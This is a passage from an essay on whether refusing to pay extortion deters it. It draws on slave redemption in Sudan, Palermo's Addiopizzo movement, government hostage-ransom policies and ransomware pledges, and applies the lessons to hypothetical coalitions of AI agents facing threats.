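| Extra people captured | 0 | 1,200 |
| Net reduction in slaves | 800 | 400 |
| Redeemers' cost per person, net | $50 | $120 |

In the second case the redeemers buy 1,600 people, of whom 400 would otherwise have gone to owners and 1,200 would otherwise have stayed free. Only a quarter of their purchases reduce slavery. In general, that fraction is

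(fall in owners' purchases) / (fall in owners' purchases + rise in captures).

In this model, redemption does no net harm as long as a higher price never makes owners want more slaves.

However, the model counts people in slavery but not what they suffer on the way there. In the second example, raiders capture 2,200 people instead of 1,000. A village that cared mainly about how often raiders came would be worse off, even though fewer people ended up as slaves. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) reaches a similar result with a model in which buyers and sellers need time to find one another. In that model, redemption can slow the flow of people into slavery while increasing the number whom raiders capture, and it need not raise the price of a captive. So even if the price in Sudan did stay the same, as the redeemers said, that would not show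 that their money was harmless.

The supply-and-demand argument is less reassuring for a coalition facing extortion than it was for Bunzl. Redeemers do good only by outbidding owners. If there were no owners, there would be no purchases to reduce, so the fraction would be zero, and every captive the redeemers bought would be someone raiders had taken in order to sell to them. The landowner's threat is similar, because nobody else is bidding for the marsh.

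The redeemers in Sudan had a shared stake and common funds, and each organisation made its own decisions about buying captives' freedom. But the donors lived thousands of miles from the raids, and the villages that would suffer any extra raids encouraged by the payments had no say in them. The 1,000 members in the earlier example had reason to refuse the gang because the next victim would be one of them. A coalition of AI agents that pays to protect people or places far from its principals would lack that reason to refuse, as the donors did.

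Nobody can tell from the Sudanese case how many extra raids redemption caused, if any. Raids rose and fell with the war, and the redeemers chose where to buy captives' freedom, so comparing the number of captives in places with and without redemption would mostly reflect differences in the fighting.

### Shopkeepers who refuse in public

In 1991 the Sicilian mafia murdered Libero Grassi, a Palermo manufacturer who had publicly refused to pay it protection money (*pizzo*). According to *Curtailing Corruption* (2017), the Sicilian branch of the national employers' confederation had abandoned and even criticised him. Business associations discouraged their members from going to the police, since many members were paying or had ties to the mafia. People thought it foolish to refuse alone, because the mafia always punished those who did.

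Addiopizzo ("goodbye, pizzo") tries to get businesses to refuse together. It began one night in June 2004, when a few young activists covered Palermo with stickers saying that a people who pay the pizzo have no dignity. Businesses that join sign a declaration that they do not pay. Addiopizzo publishes their names and asks consumers to shop with them, under the slogan "pay those who do not pay". Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Resisting the Extortion Racket*, report that the list had just over 100 businesses in 2006 and about 820 in 2012, counting branches separately. More than 1,000 had belonged at some point. This is still a minority, since by one 2010 estimate over 80% of Palermo's firms and shops paid.

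The members make a joint decision, or something close to it, and have no common fund for ransoms. They share a cause but, unlike the marsh's admirers, have no shared stake, since a fire in one shop does not burn down the others. Their arrangement comes close to what the second and third views recommend. A commitment to refuse can deter extortion only if the extorter knows about it beforehand, and the mafia can see from a published list who will refuse. The consumers' money goes to the shops that refuse, so it makes refusal cheaper without making a ransom more affordable.

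Some evidence suggests that collectors leave members alone. Battisti and colleagues cite a statement that mafiosi prefer not to retaliate against Addiopizzo firms because it would attract the police. Suppose a clan demands €1,500 from a shop, asking costs it nothing, and punishing a refusal costs it the equivalent of €500. The demand is worthwhile if the chance of payment is above 25%. If attacking a listed shop leads to an investigation that costs the clan €15,000, this break-even probability rises to about 91%. The chance that a shop on a public list of refusers will pay is probably lower than that.

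But local newspapers have reported intimidation of members, and neighbours boycotted one bakery after it joined. Battisti and colleagues point out that judging the risk of joining would require data on how often the mafia intimidates non-members, which they did not have.

Even with such data, a simple comparison would mislead, because the firms that join already differ from those that don't. The researchers compared 150 member companies with 483 others and found that firms were more likely to join if they were younger, had fewer assets, had more employees, had more skilled staff, or were in better-educated districts. A new business in a prosperous street might get fewer visits from collectors with or without a sticker on its door. Members may not always refuse to pay, either. Some mafia bosses have suggested joining anti-mafia groups as a cover, and Addiopizzo has expelled a few members that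 were playing a double game.

*Social change and anti-mafia movements* (2019) compared a map of extortion in Palermo between 2004 and 2015 with a map of Addiopizzo's members. It found marked differences between districts, but cautioned that the data were problematic. Extortion is hard to measure because it is mostly invisible unless someone reports it. LiveSicilia's *Palermo, su 21 attentati solo una denuncia di richiesta di pizzo* (2026) reported that after 21 attacks in Palermo, only one victim had told the authorities about a demand for money. If Addiopizzo persuades people to go to the police, recorded extortion could rise in the districts where the group is most effective.

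Researchers who have studied the movement closely tend to think it has worked. Lipari and Andrighetto (2020), in *The change in social norms in the Mafia's territories*, credit it with reducing payments in Palermo and suggest it did so partly by changing what people considered normal. Vaccaro and Palazzo (2015), in *Values against Violence*, followed the organisation over several years. In Battisti and colleagues' summary, they emphasise how it built credibility and promoted values such as dignity and legality. If they are right, shared values were part of the defence, because those values gave shopkeepers a reason to join and customers a reason to support them. This evidence doesn't show whether the mafia made fewer demands overall or shifted them to shops that were not on the list.

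Cosa Nostra still demands protection money in Palermo. In August 2026, Addiopizzo warned that extortion continued in the city (La Mela, 2026, *L'allarme di Addiopizzo sulle estorsioni a Palermo*). That November, *Palermo, Cosa nostra torna a chiedere il pizzo per Natale* (Sicilianews24, 2026) reported that clans were increasing their demands before Christmas, to as much as €1,500 in some cases.

The state provides much of the support that makes refusing to pay bearable. Ferraro (2026), in *Cosa nostra bussa alla porta dei negozi, allarme Natale a Palermo*, lists what a business owner in Palermo can get by reporting extortion: compensation for damage and lost earnings, more time to pay taxes and mortgages, a city grant of €5,000 to €10,000 and 30% off the waste tax. Prosecutors have also investigated several shopkeepers in the Brancaccio area for aiding their extorters by keeping quiet about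 them. The shopkeepers later paid reparations to an anti-racket association, which used the money for a campaign urging other shopkeepers to talk to it before they pay.

So Addiopizzo's members rely on the law as well as their promise. The law makes refusing less damaging and paying more damaging, and it sets penalties for retaliation. A coalition of AI agents could copy the public list quite easily, and could probably check its members' payments better than Addiopizzo can. Replacing the police would be much harder. Without them, an extorter who wanted to scare many other victims into paying could use the list to choose whom to punish first, and a member might be no safer than Grassi was.

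## Does refusing to pay deter hostage-takers?

Palermo's shopkeepers can call the police, but when militants in Syria or Mali seize a foreigner, the hostage's government can rarely arrest anyone. It has to decide whether to meet the captors' demands. The United States and Britain have a no-concessions policy, meaning they refuse in advance to pay ransoms or grant other demands. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and several other countries have reportedly paid, although their governments tend to deny it.

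Each of these countries is a coalition that has pooled almost everything. Its citizens care about one another to some degree, their taxes make up a common fund, and one government decides for all of them. But the governments respond differently to demands, and if the third view is right, that should affect how often kidnappers target their citizens.

The American policy of refusing concessions to hostage-takers began as President Nixon's answer about one case, and deterrence later became its main justification. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the policy to 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. The group's demands included the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give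 in to blackmail, and hours later the captors murdered both Americans and a Belgian official.

A country's policy of refusing to pay could lead to fewer kidnappings and less money for kidnappers, but leave people already in captivity worse off. Studies disagree partly because they measure different effects.

### What happened after concessions

In 2012 David Cohen, then the American official in charge of fighting terrorist financing, said that hostage-takers seemed to avoid Americans and Britons because they knew they would get no ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this idea on political kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. They sorted the hostages' countries into three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. The last two groups overlap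 because eight of those ten countries are also in the EU.

Jenkins reports how often hostage-takers won a concession from somebody in each group:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the EU | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Kidnappings rise and fall for reasons unrelated to ransoms, such as the start of a war, so comparing years with many concessions to years with few would be misleading. Brandt and colleagues instead used a changepoint model, which assumes that kidnappings are rare events that happen at some average rate, say two a month. The model uses the kidnapping counts to estimate when that rate jumped to a new level, so the researchers don't have to choose the dates. They could then estimate how much the rate rose when hostage-takers had won concessions.

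Brandt and colleagues estimated that such successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. The 87% is the estimated increase that the United States and Britain avoided by mostly refusing. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release (Horner, 2016), presents the 87% as a different comparison, between countries that negotiate and countries that don't.

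A coalition that decides for all its members should refuse every demand if each payment leads to at least one new demand. Sandler told Horner that each hostage freed by giving in leads to roughly one more kidnapping, which is about that threshold. But the study's figures are consistent with a much higher or lower number. Concessions raised the kidnapping rate by 72% for the ten paying countries after 2008. Suppose these countries would have had 100 kidnappings without concessions and had 172 with them. If they conceded in 24% of those 172 cases, or 41 times, each concession led to about 1.8 extra kidnappings. But governments hide ransoms, and if these countries really conceded in 80% of cases, each concession led to only about half an extra kidnapping. It would then make sense to pay any demand smaller than about half the loss from refusing.

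All these estimates assume that the concessions caused the extra kidnappings. A militant group that captures a new province may kidnap more foreigners and also bargain better, because rescuers can't reach it. Its successes and its kidnappings would then rise together even if earlier ransoms had encouraged nobody. A changepoint can capture a sudden shift, but a gradual one is harder to separate from the effect of ransoms. The American estimate also relies on very few concessions. Horner mentions 84 American victims since 2001, and 10.7% of them is about nine people.

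### Whose citizens kidnappers take

A simpler way to look for deterrence is to count hostages by nationality. Jenkins did this with a University of Maryland terrorism database that goes back to 1970. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a report from a research centre at the West Point military academy, collected 1,485 cases of Westerners kidnapped abroad by armed groups between 2001 and mid-2015. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the Washington think tank New America, counted 1,185 such hostages between 2001 and 2016. The columns below give the three counts in that order.

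| Hostages' nationality | 1970–2016 | 2001–2015 | 2001–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 356 | 168 | 225 |
| British | 149 | 149 | 137 |
| French | 143 | 136 | 143 |
| German | 108 | 123 | not given |
| Italian | not given | 154 | 148 |

Americans and Britons rank at or near the top among kidnapped nationalities, though one might expect them to rank near the bottom if their governments' refusal to pay protected them. Jenkins found no correlation between a government's policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped, and New America came to the same conclusion. Loertscher and Milton found little sign that jihadist groups target particular nationalities.

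But the counts are poor evidence. Jenkins's database lists 94 Americans for 2000 to 2016, while New America found 225 in almost the same years. Loertscher and Milton compared four existing databases and found that only a third of the entries appeared in more than one. They found another 821 victims who were in none. A few large incidents can also change a country's total. In 2014 Islamic State seized 77 Turkish consulate workers and truck drivers, who make up a third of the Turkish victims in the West Point data.

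The worst problem is that nobody knows how many citizens of each country were in the places where kidnappers operate. If kidnappers took 20 Americans and 20 French people in a region that had 10,000 Americans and 2,000 French people, each French person would have faced five times the risk. Americans may top the list because so many of them work in dangerous places. If so, their government's policy could be protecting them even though the totals don't show it.

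Loertscher and Milton tried to avoid this problem by looking at trends. If jihadists had learned which governments pay, kidnappings of those countries' citizens should have risen relative to kidnappings of Westerners in general. None of the six countries with the most victims clearly showed this pattern. Kidnappings of French citizens did not noticeably increase, although the press often accuses France of paying. But jihadists took only 42 French citizens in the whole period, or about three a year, so the method could have detected only a large change.

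Some of their other figures suggest that jihadists may prefer hostages from countries that pay. Jihadists carried out 31% of all kidnappings of French citizens and 28% of those of Germans, compared with 23% for Americans and 17% for Britons. But Italy's share was about the same as Britain's, even though Italy has reportedly paid. France's share may have more to do with its old ties to the parts of Africa where jihadists were active than with ransoms.

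### Captors who don't know, believe or care

Jenkins gives three reasons why refusing to pay might not deter kidnappers, even though in theory it should. One is that some kidnappers have never heard of the policy. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 American kidnappings in his data. Another is that some kidnappers don't know whom they have caught. When gunmen in Nigeria seized an Argentine engineer in 2015, he tried to explain where he came from, and they confused "South America" with "American". The local police thought the gunmen had taken him because he was white.

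Other kidnappers know the policy but don't believe it. They may think that a rescue they heard about was really a secret deal, or expect a family or employer to pay even if the government refuses. Governments have also broken their own rules. Even a small chance of a ransom can be enough for these kidnappers to go ahead. Suppose it costs $100,000 to capture and guard a foreigner, killing him costs nothing, and the usual ransom is $5 million. The kidnapper then breaks even if the chance of a ransom is 2%. The captors of Americans won concessions in about 11% of cases after 2001, so on these invented costs a kidnapper who knew that rate would still take Americans.

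The third group wants something that a government can't withhold by refusing to pay. Jenkins mentions publicity, human shields, pressure on some other government, and an excuse to murder a hostage and blame his country for being stubborn. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an essay arguing that governments should pay, terrorists' first demands are usually political and money is often a "Plan B". Islamic State made no ransom demands for the 17 hostages it held in Syria until at least November 2013, many months after their capture. Criminal gangs do want money, but they don't care whether it comes from a government or a family. Jenkins thinks they probably carried out most of the 118 American kidnappings in his data for which nobody identified the perpetrators.

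Refusal is more promising against the landowner who threatens the marsh than against these kidnappers. She has to address her letter to somebody, so she can identify the recipient and read its policy first. She would also rather not drain the marsh. A threatener who wants to damage the coalition anyway, or to make it look heartless, would behave more like Islamic State, and a commitment not to pay would do little to stop them.

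### How both findings could be true

Brandt and colleagues think that concessions lead to more kidnappings, but the other three studies find that countries that concede do not have more of their citizens kidnapped. Both claims could be true if kidnappers take whatever foreigners they can find.

Suppose twenty countries have equal numbers of citizens in a region, kidnappers can't tell them apart, and every country pays $5 million for a hostage. If one country stops paying, the average captive brings in $4.75 million. Kidnappers may then take slightly fewer foreigners of every nationality, but only the refusing country's citizens die because of the policy. A researcher comparing nationalities would miss the benefit because all of them share it equally.

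Paying ransoms, by contrast, seems to encourage kidnapping. Loertscher and Milton accept that ransoms might encourage terrorists to kidnap more people in general, even if they don't encourage them to target a particular nationality. Jenkins admits he is on soft ground, but he also thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnappings is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters them.

This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Brandt and colleagues estimated effects for each group's own citizens, and their result depends on kidnappers having some idea of whom they are taking. Jenkins says reconciling the findings will take further analysis. The example still matters for AI coalitions. If an extorter attacks agents without knowing which coalition they belong to, as a gang might with software that locks any computer it reaches, one coalition's refusal mostly protects agents outside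 it. To protect its own members, the coalition would need to persuade many others to refuse as well, or make its members easy to recognise before an attack.

We could settle the question if we knew how many Americans kidnappers would have taken had the United States paid ransoms. Nobody can observe that, so Brandt and colleagues had to estimate it. The closest thing to an experiment is France, which moved towards refusing to pay in 2010. Jihadists then kidnapped an unusually large number of French citizens in 2013, across seven countries. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because seven of the victims belonged to one family in Cameroon and France was still paying some ransoms.

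### Catching the kidnappers

Jenkins thinks that what happens to kidnappers matters more than whether anyone pays them. He bases this partly on RAND's research in the 1970s, when guerrillas in several Latin American countries were kidnapping diplomats. Brazil's government gave in each time, and the number of prisoners it released rose from 15 for the American ambassador in 1969 to 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador in 1970. When Uruguay's government refused to release 150 prisoners, the guerrillas killed an American adviser and kept kidnapping people.

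By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in both countries. Jenkins credits both governments' brutal destruction of the guerrilla groups. Brazil's police reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping and often used torture. With so few countries to compare and so much else going on, nobody can say how much the arrests contributed, but the difference in policy on concessions clearly didn't decide the outcome.

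Families inside the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Suppose a kidnapper could collect $1 million but thinks he has an 80% chance of going to prison, and he would pay $2 million to avoid the sentence. His expected punishment is equivalent to losing $1.6 million, so the crime isn't worthwhile even if the family is certain to pay.

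Brandt and colleagues found that killing or wounding terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. This needn't contradict Jenkins, because a group can suffer casualties and still be able to kidnap. The finding does suggest that punishment is less of a deterrent to people who are willing to die than to people who want money and expect to live to spend it. A coalition of AI agents facing ordinary extorters might therefore gain more from tracing them than from promising never to pay.

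### The $50 million ransom in Mali

Refusing to pay keeps money from the captors as long as nobody else pays, whether or not it reduces the number of kidnappings. How much this matters depends on the group. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017) puts ransoms at no more than about 4% of Islamic State's income in 2014. In Mali, by contrast, one ransom payment seems to have changed the course of a war.

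*A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* (Lewis, 2026) describes a United Nations report on a ransom paid to JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate with 7,000 to 8,000 fighters in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. According to the report, JNIM received about $50 million for one hostage in 2025, and the money played a key role in financing its offensive across Mali. Some of it also went to al-Qaeda's central leadership and its branch in Yemen. In April 2026, JNIM and its allies attacked the capital and several other towns and killed the defence minister. Three regional sources told Lewis that the United Arab Emirates had paid the ransom to free one of its citizens. An Emirati official did not address the case directly but said the country worked to cut off extremists' funding.

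Ransoms for foreigners in the region are usually $4 million to $6 million, according to Lewis's sources. The amount is uncertain even for this famous case. Timbuktu Institute's *JNIM Offensive* (2025) gives a range of $50 million to $70 million.

An earlier UN report, attached to the Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), said that ransoms had encouraged JNIM to treat kidnapping as a key source of revenue and made foreigners "prime targets". According to the report, the group had abducted more than 20 foreigners around the capital and in southern Mali. Newser's *In Africa's Sahel, Foreigner Abductions Abound* (2026) cites the conflict monitor ACLED's count of at least 30 incidents in Mali and Niger by late November 2025, a sharp increase.

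The large ransom can't have started this increase. The Timbuktu Institute describes the kidnapping of three Indians from a cement factory on 1 July 2025, followed by attacks on six Chinese industrial sites in late July and August. JNIM was also gaining territory and trying to cripple Mali's economy, and kidnapping foreign workers helped it do so. Smaller ransoms may have encouraged the early kidnappings, but the war alone could explain much of the rise.

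The victims came from countries with very different relationships to JNIM. Gulf Today's *Al Qaeda affiliate kidnaps three Egyptians in Mali* (2025) lists Indian, Chinese and Iranian victims in Mali, and an American missionary kidnapped in neighbouring Niger that October. The kidnappers seem more likely to have taken whichever foreigners they could reach than to have chosen countries that pay, though a list of victims can't show whom they passed over.

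One enormous ransom can still make every foreigner a more attractive target. If JNIM thinks that nineteen hostages in twenty will bring $5 million and the twentieth will bring $50 million, the average is $7.25 million, or 45% more than if all twenty brought $5 million. This can endanger even people whose countries would never pay so much, because the kidnappers may not learn who is valuable until after the capture. A coalition with one very rich member could put the others at risk in the same way if outsiders couldn't tell which member's agent they were threatening.

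### The people already in captivity

In March 2013 kidnappers in Syria seized Federico Motka and David Haines, two aid workers who were travelling together. The same group held both men in the same prison. Motka's captors released him, an Italian, in May 2014, and Islamic State beheaded Haines, who was British, four months later.

New America found that 81% of jihadist groups' hostages from EU countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists murdered 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. In their data, jihadists released 81% of Italians and 69% of French citizens, but only 24% of Britons and 16% of Americans.

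Refusing to pay is only one possible reason so many American hostages died. The United States was fighting Islamic State and other jihadist groups, and some captors wanted revenge. The 47% is about 18 deaths among 38 American hostages. In New America's separate count, Islamic State and its predecessors murdered 13 of the 15 Americans they took, so one unusually murderous organisation was probably responsible for most of these deaths. When jihadists killed a Western hostage, they did so within the first 30 days in 73% of cases, often too soon for a long negotiation to have failed. But captors who expect no ransom have less reason to keep a hostage alive.

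France helps to separate the two explanations, because jihadists also regard it as an enemy. French hostages were far more likely than American ones to go free, which suggests that paying saves lives. New America found that 12 of the 16 French deaths in its database came after France began to harden its policy in 2010. But at least five of those 12 hostages died during rescue attempts or in revenge for actual or threatened raids. Attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage about 20% of the time. A government can refuse to pay without attempting a rescue, so the 12 deaths overstate the harm of refusal alone.

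One can combine these figures to ask whether refusing to pay saves more people than it harms. Suppose Brandt and colleagues are right that paying would mean 87% more kidnappings of Americans, and suppose Americans would then go free as often as other EU hostages.

| | Government pays | Government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnappings | 187 | 100 |
| Share of hostages who don't go free | 19% | 75% |
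| Hostages who don't go free | 36 | 75 |

On these assumptions, refusing prevents 87 kidnappings but more than doubles the number of hostages who never go free. So a policy can deter a large share of threats and still do more harm than it prevents.

However, jihadists hate the United States, so they might free American hostages less often than European ones even if it paid. If the 87% is right, paying would do better than refusing only if it freed at least 60% of American hostages. Jihadists released 69% of French hostages and 50% of German ones. The table also leaves out what captors do with the money. If a ransom funds an offensive like the one in Mali, the offensive may kill far more people than the ransom frees.

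A coalition with a shared stake could weigh this differently. When a government refuses a ransom, the hostage and his family suffer most of the harm, while millions of other citizens lose little and may gain some safety. If the landowner drains the marsh, every coalition member loses something they care about, so the members may be less willing than a government to accept harm now in return for fewer threats later. They would at least be deciding about a loss they all bear, whereas the hostage has no say in whether his government pays.

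## Can governments keep a promise to refuse?

Before anyone is captured, a government can easily promise never to pay a ransom. Once militants hold one of its citizens, keeping the promise may lead to that person's death and can no longer deter the kidnapping. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to apply it. Kidnappers can foresee this, so they may ignore the promise from the beginning.

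In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating with terrorists. The government in the game chooses both whether to negotiate and how much to spend on making terrorists' operations fail. A small example with invented numbers shows why the two choices should be considered together.

### The captive who is too valuable to lose

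Suppose a government thinks that paying a ransom does 20 units of harm, counting the money, the embarrassment and the later kidnappings it will encourage, and that losing a typical hostage does 10. It will refuse to pay for a typical hostage. But for one citizen in twenty, such as a minister's daughter or an intelligence officer who knows the names of secret agents, the loss would do 100 units of harm, so the government will pay even if it has promised not to.

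Suppose a kidnapper's break-even probability is again 2%, but he can't tell valuable citizens from the rest. Each captive gives him a 5% chance of a ransom, so he kidnaps anyone he can. Out of every 100 captives, the government ransoms five and abandons 95, for a total loss of 1,050 units. If he were sure that the government would refuse to ransom even those five, he would kidnap nobody.

So an exception for a few people can stop the promise from protecting anyone. The damage depends on the break-even probability, the chance of a ransom at which kidnapping becomes worthwhile. If only one citizen in 100 were valuable enough to ransom, a kidnapper who chose at random would have a 1% chance of being paid, which is too low to make it worthwhile. If he could recognise the valuable ones, he would take only them, like a captor who knew that Jewish communities would pay any price for a scholar.

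The government could refuse in every case, but some kidnappers will not know about the policy, and others will not believe it or care. The government then loses 14.5 units per kidnapping on average, compared with 10.5 if it keeps its exception. Refusing without exceptions is therefore better only if it prevents more than about 28% of the kidnappings that would otherwise happen. Studies of hostage-taking disagree too much for any government to be confident that it would.

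Spending on protection can make up for a weak promise. If guards and armoured cars stop 60% of attempts, the kidnapper's chance of a ransom per attempt falls from 5% to 2%, where he only breaks even. For the same result, a government that ransomed one captive in ten would have to stop 80% of attempts, and one that always paid would have to stop 98%.

A government can also try to ensure that it would lose more by breaking its promise. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the American policy as an example. Someone who publicly announces that she will never give in would lose credibility if she did, which makes the announcement easier to believe. In the example above, the loss of credibility would have to exceed 80 units before the government refused to ransom even its most valuable citizens. A public promise is much weaker against payments that a government thinks it can hide. If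 a secret payment had only a one in four chance of coming out, the loss would have to exceed 320 units.

### American policy after Khartoum

The United States has not always refused to pay ransoms. It ransomed sailors from the Barbary pirates of North Africa before going to war with them, and again as part of the settlement afterwards. In 1970, when guerrillas in Uruguay held an American adviser, officials in Washington urged the Uruguayan government to negotiate and pay. According to Jenkins, they also considered offering a ransom disguised as a reward for information.

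After Nixon's statement in 1973, the American government mostly kept its promise by letting others make the concessions. In 1985, hijackers forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon and demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. Israel freed some of them during the negotiations, while denying any connection, and 700 more after the last hostages were released. The United States promised only that it would not retaliate against Lebanon. Its policy survived on paper, but the hijackers had got what they asked for, and someone planning the next hijacking would care more about that than about which government had freed the prisoners.

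The Reagan administration broke its promise to refuse. Shia groups in Lebanon with ties to Iran were holding several Americans, and the administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing them. The captors released hostages one at a time and kidnapped others, which gave them what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of hostages to trade. If captors replace every hostage they release, each concession brings one new demand, which is the point at which a coalition should refuse every demand, however small. The sales stopped only when the press exposed them in late 1986.

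The episode is close to what time inconsistency predicts, and American politics helps explain it. Many people believe President Carter lost the 1980 election partly because he could not free the Americans held at the embassy in Tehran. A president who refuses to pay risks being blamed for leaving the captives where they are, but a secret payment can cause a scandal only if it is discovered.

Prisoner exchanges are harder to classify. In 2014, the United States released five Taliban leaders in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured soldier. Within weeks, reports appeared that the United States had refused to pay Islamic State for the journalist James Foley, whose captors had reportedly demanded $132 million. In RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Jenkins argues that the two decisions were consistent, because armies have long exchanged prisoners, Foley was a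 civilian held by terrorists, and an exchange gives the enemy no money. The distinction is reasonable, but Jenkins concedes that outsiders may not understand it. A kidnapper who hears only that the Americans gave up five men for one may conclude that the United States will bargain.

Uncertainty of this kind also hurts a government that does refuse. In 2014, Qatar negotiated the release of Peter Theo Curtis, an American journalist whom al-Qaeda's branch in Syria had held for 22 months. His family and the American and Qatari governments denied that anyone had paid, but nobody could prove it, and people speculated about a ransom because Qatar had reportedly helped arrange ransoms for Europeans.

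Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped the British ambassador in 1971 and released him eight months later, although Uruguay had freed no prisoners in exchange. People saw this as a victory for refusing to make concessions. In 2002, a British newspaper reported that the release had followed a secret payment of £42,000, worth about $880,000 in 2016 money, which Chile's president had arranged. If so, a payment helped build Britain's reputation for not paying. The guerrillas would have known about the payment, but kidnappers elsewhere would not, so it may have done the policy little harm in the thirty years before the report.

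Governments can also return to refusing after giving in. In 1975, West Germany released prisoners to save a candidate for mayor of Berlin who had been kidnapped by a German terrorist group. This may have encouraged another group, the Red Army Faction, to kidnap the head of the employers' federation and demand the release of its leaders. This time the government refused. Palestinian allies of the group hijacked an airliner, but commandos rescued the passengers. Three of the imprisoned leaders then killed themselves, and the kidnappers murdered their hostage. German terrorists carried out no more kidnappings after that, but Jenkins connects this mainly with the deaths of the leaders, so the end of the kidnappings is only weak evidence that refusing worked.

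### Eight governments promise together

In June 2013, the leaders of the G8 jointly rejected paying ransoms to terrorists. Four of the eight countries (Italy, France, Germany and Canada) were on Brandt and colleagues' list of countries that reportedly pay.

We can't establish from public evidence which governments kept the pledge. The Italian aid worker Federico Motka was released less than a year after it was made, which fits the suspicion that Italy still paid ransoms but doesn't prove it. In 2018 Jenkins still described France and Germany as the two countries that people presume to pay regularly. His evidence covers many years before the pledge, so it can't show whether either government paid less often afterwards.

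There was good reason to doubt the pledge from the start. If kidnappers don't choose their victims by nationality, each government does best by quietly paying for its own citizens while the others refuse. The same free-riding stops people from funding a marsh, and here it benefits the kidnappers. A joint promise could overcome it only if the governments could see one another's payments and punish those that paid.

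### When kidnappers turn to somebody else

Argentina's government took a hard line when guerrillas began kidnapping people in the early 1970s. The guerrillas turned to companies, though they worried at first that asking for cash would make them look like common criminals. In May 1971 they demanded that a company hand out food in poor neighbourhoods, and it did. The next kidnappers wanted the government to free prisoners and the company to rehire sacked workers and spend $1 million on shoes and school supplies for poor children. The government refused and searched for the hideout, and the hostage died in the rescue attempt. In 1972, kidnappers asked only for cash and received it.

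Ransom demands then rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Kidnappers took one Coca-Cola executive and soon two more. When foreign companies brought their expatriate staff home, the guerrillas kidnapped local employees instead, and the companies felt equally obliged to negotiate for them. Kidnapping also raised far more money than the alternatives. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's could get more than that for one executive. The kidnappings ended only when the military destroyed the guerrilla groups, along with much of the opposition.

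Jenkins suggests that the government's policy may have diverted kidnappers instead of deterring them. Officials perhaps became safer and executives were certainly in more danger, but nobody can say whether there were more or fewer kidnappings than there would have been if the government had paid. A coalition of AI agents would face a similar problem if its common fund refused every demand while its members kept large accounts of their own. The landowner, or a gang, would then send demands to the members. The demand for food and shoes also shows why a rule against paying ransoms should cover payments to third parties, since a threatener can ask for whatever the target finds easiest to give.

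One remedy is to forbid private payments as well. Argentina banned them but rarely interfered when companies negotiated. Criminal gangs in Italy carried out 487 ransom kidnappings between 1970 and 1982, or about 37 a year. The Italian government went further than Argentina's: it outlawed ransom payments, froze bank accounts in some cases and barred Italian insurers from selling kidnap insurance. It was also trying to stop rich families from faking kidnappings to get money past the tax and currency authorities. Colombia also outlawed payments for a while.

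Jenkins judged that the laws had little apparent effect in either country, but did not compare kidnappings before and after them. The Italian law also had a large gap, because a family that worked with the authorities could still negotiate a ransom. Where families paid anyway, with or without permission, there was no test of whether refusing would have deterred the gangs. These cases suggest that a law mostly can't make parents refuse. Jenkins points out that a ban may drive negotiations underground, and that few people would want a court to punish a family for saving someone's life.

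Freezing an account can stop a payment that the threat of punishment would not deter. A father willing to go to prison for his daughter still can't hand over money that his bank won't release, though he may borrow from friends. People who run AI agents could apply the same idea more thoroughly by giving an agent an account that can pay only approved recipients.

### Ransomware and the promises of 2023

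Ransomware gangs may steal a victim's files as well as lock them, then demand money to keep the files secret. They attack thousands of organisations. Nobody would die to protect most of these, so governments might find it easier to refuse ransom demands than they do in kidnappings. According to the law firm Pillsbury, victims in the United States paid $1.5 billion in ransoms between May 2022 and June 2023.

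The United States brought together the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of countries and organisations, in 2021. In its *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023), the members agreed that institutions under their national governments "should not pay" and strongly discouraged everyone else from paying. Cybersecurity Dive reported that all 50 members (48 countries, the European Union and Interpol) endorsed the statement.

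The pledge's wording leaves a lot of room to pay. It covers only national institutions, so a town council or a private hospital falls outside it. Pillsbury notes that even a national government may decide case by case and may make exceptions for emergencies, such as an attack on a hospital that puts patients in immediate danger. Such a victim is like a captive who is too valuable to lose. A gang that reads the pledge can work out which victims a government would find hardest to abandon.

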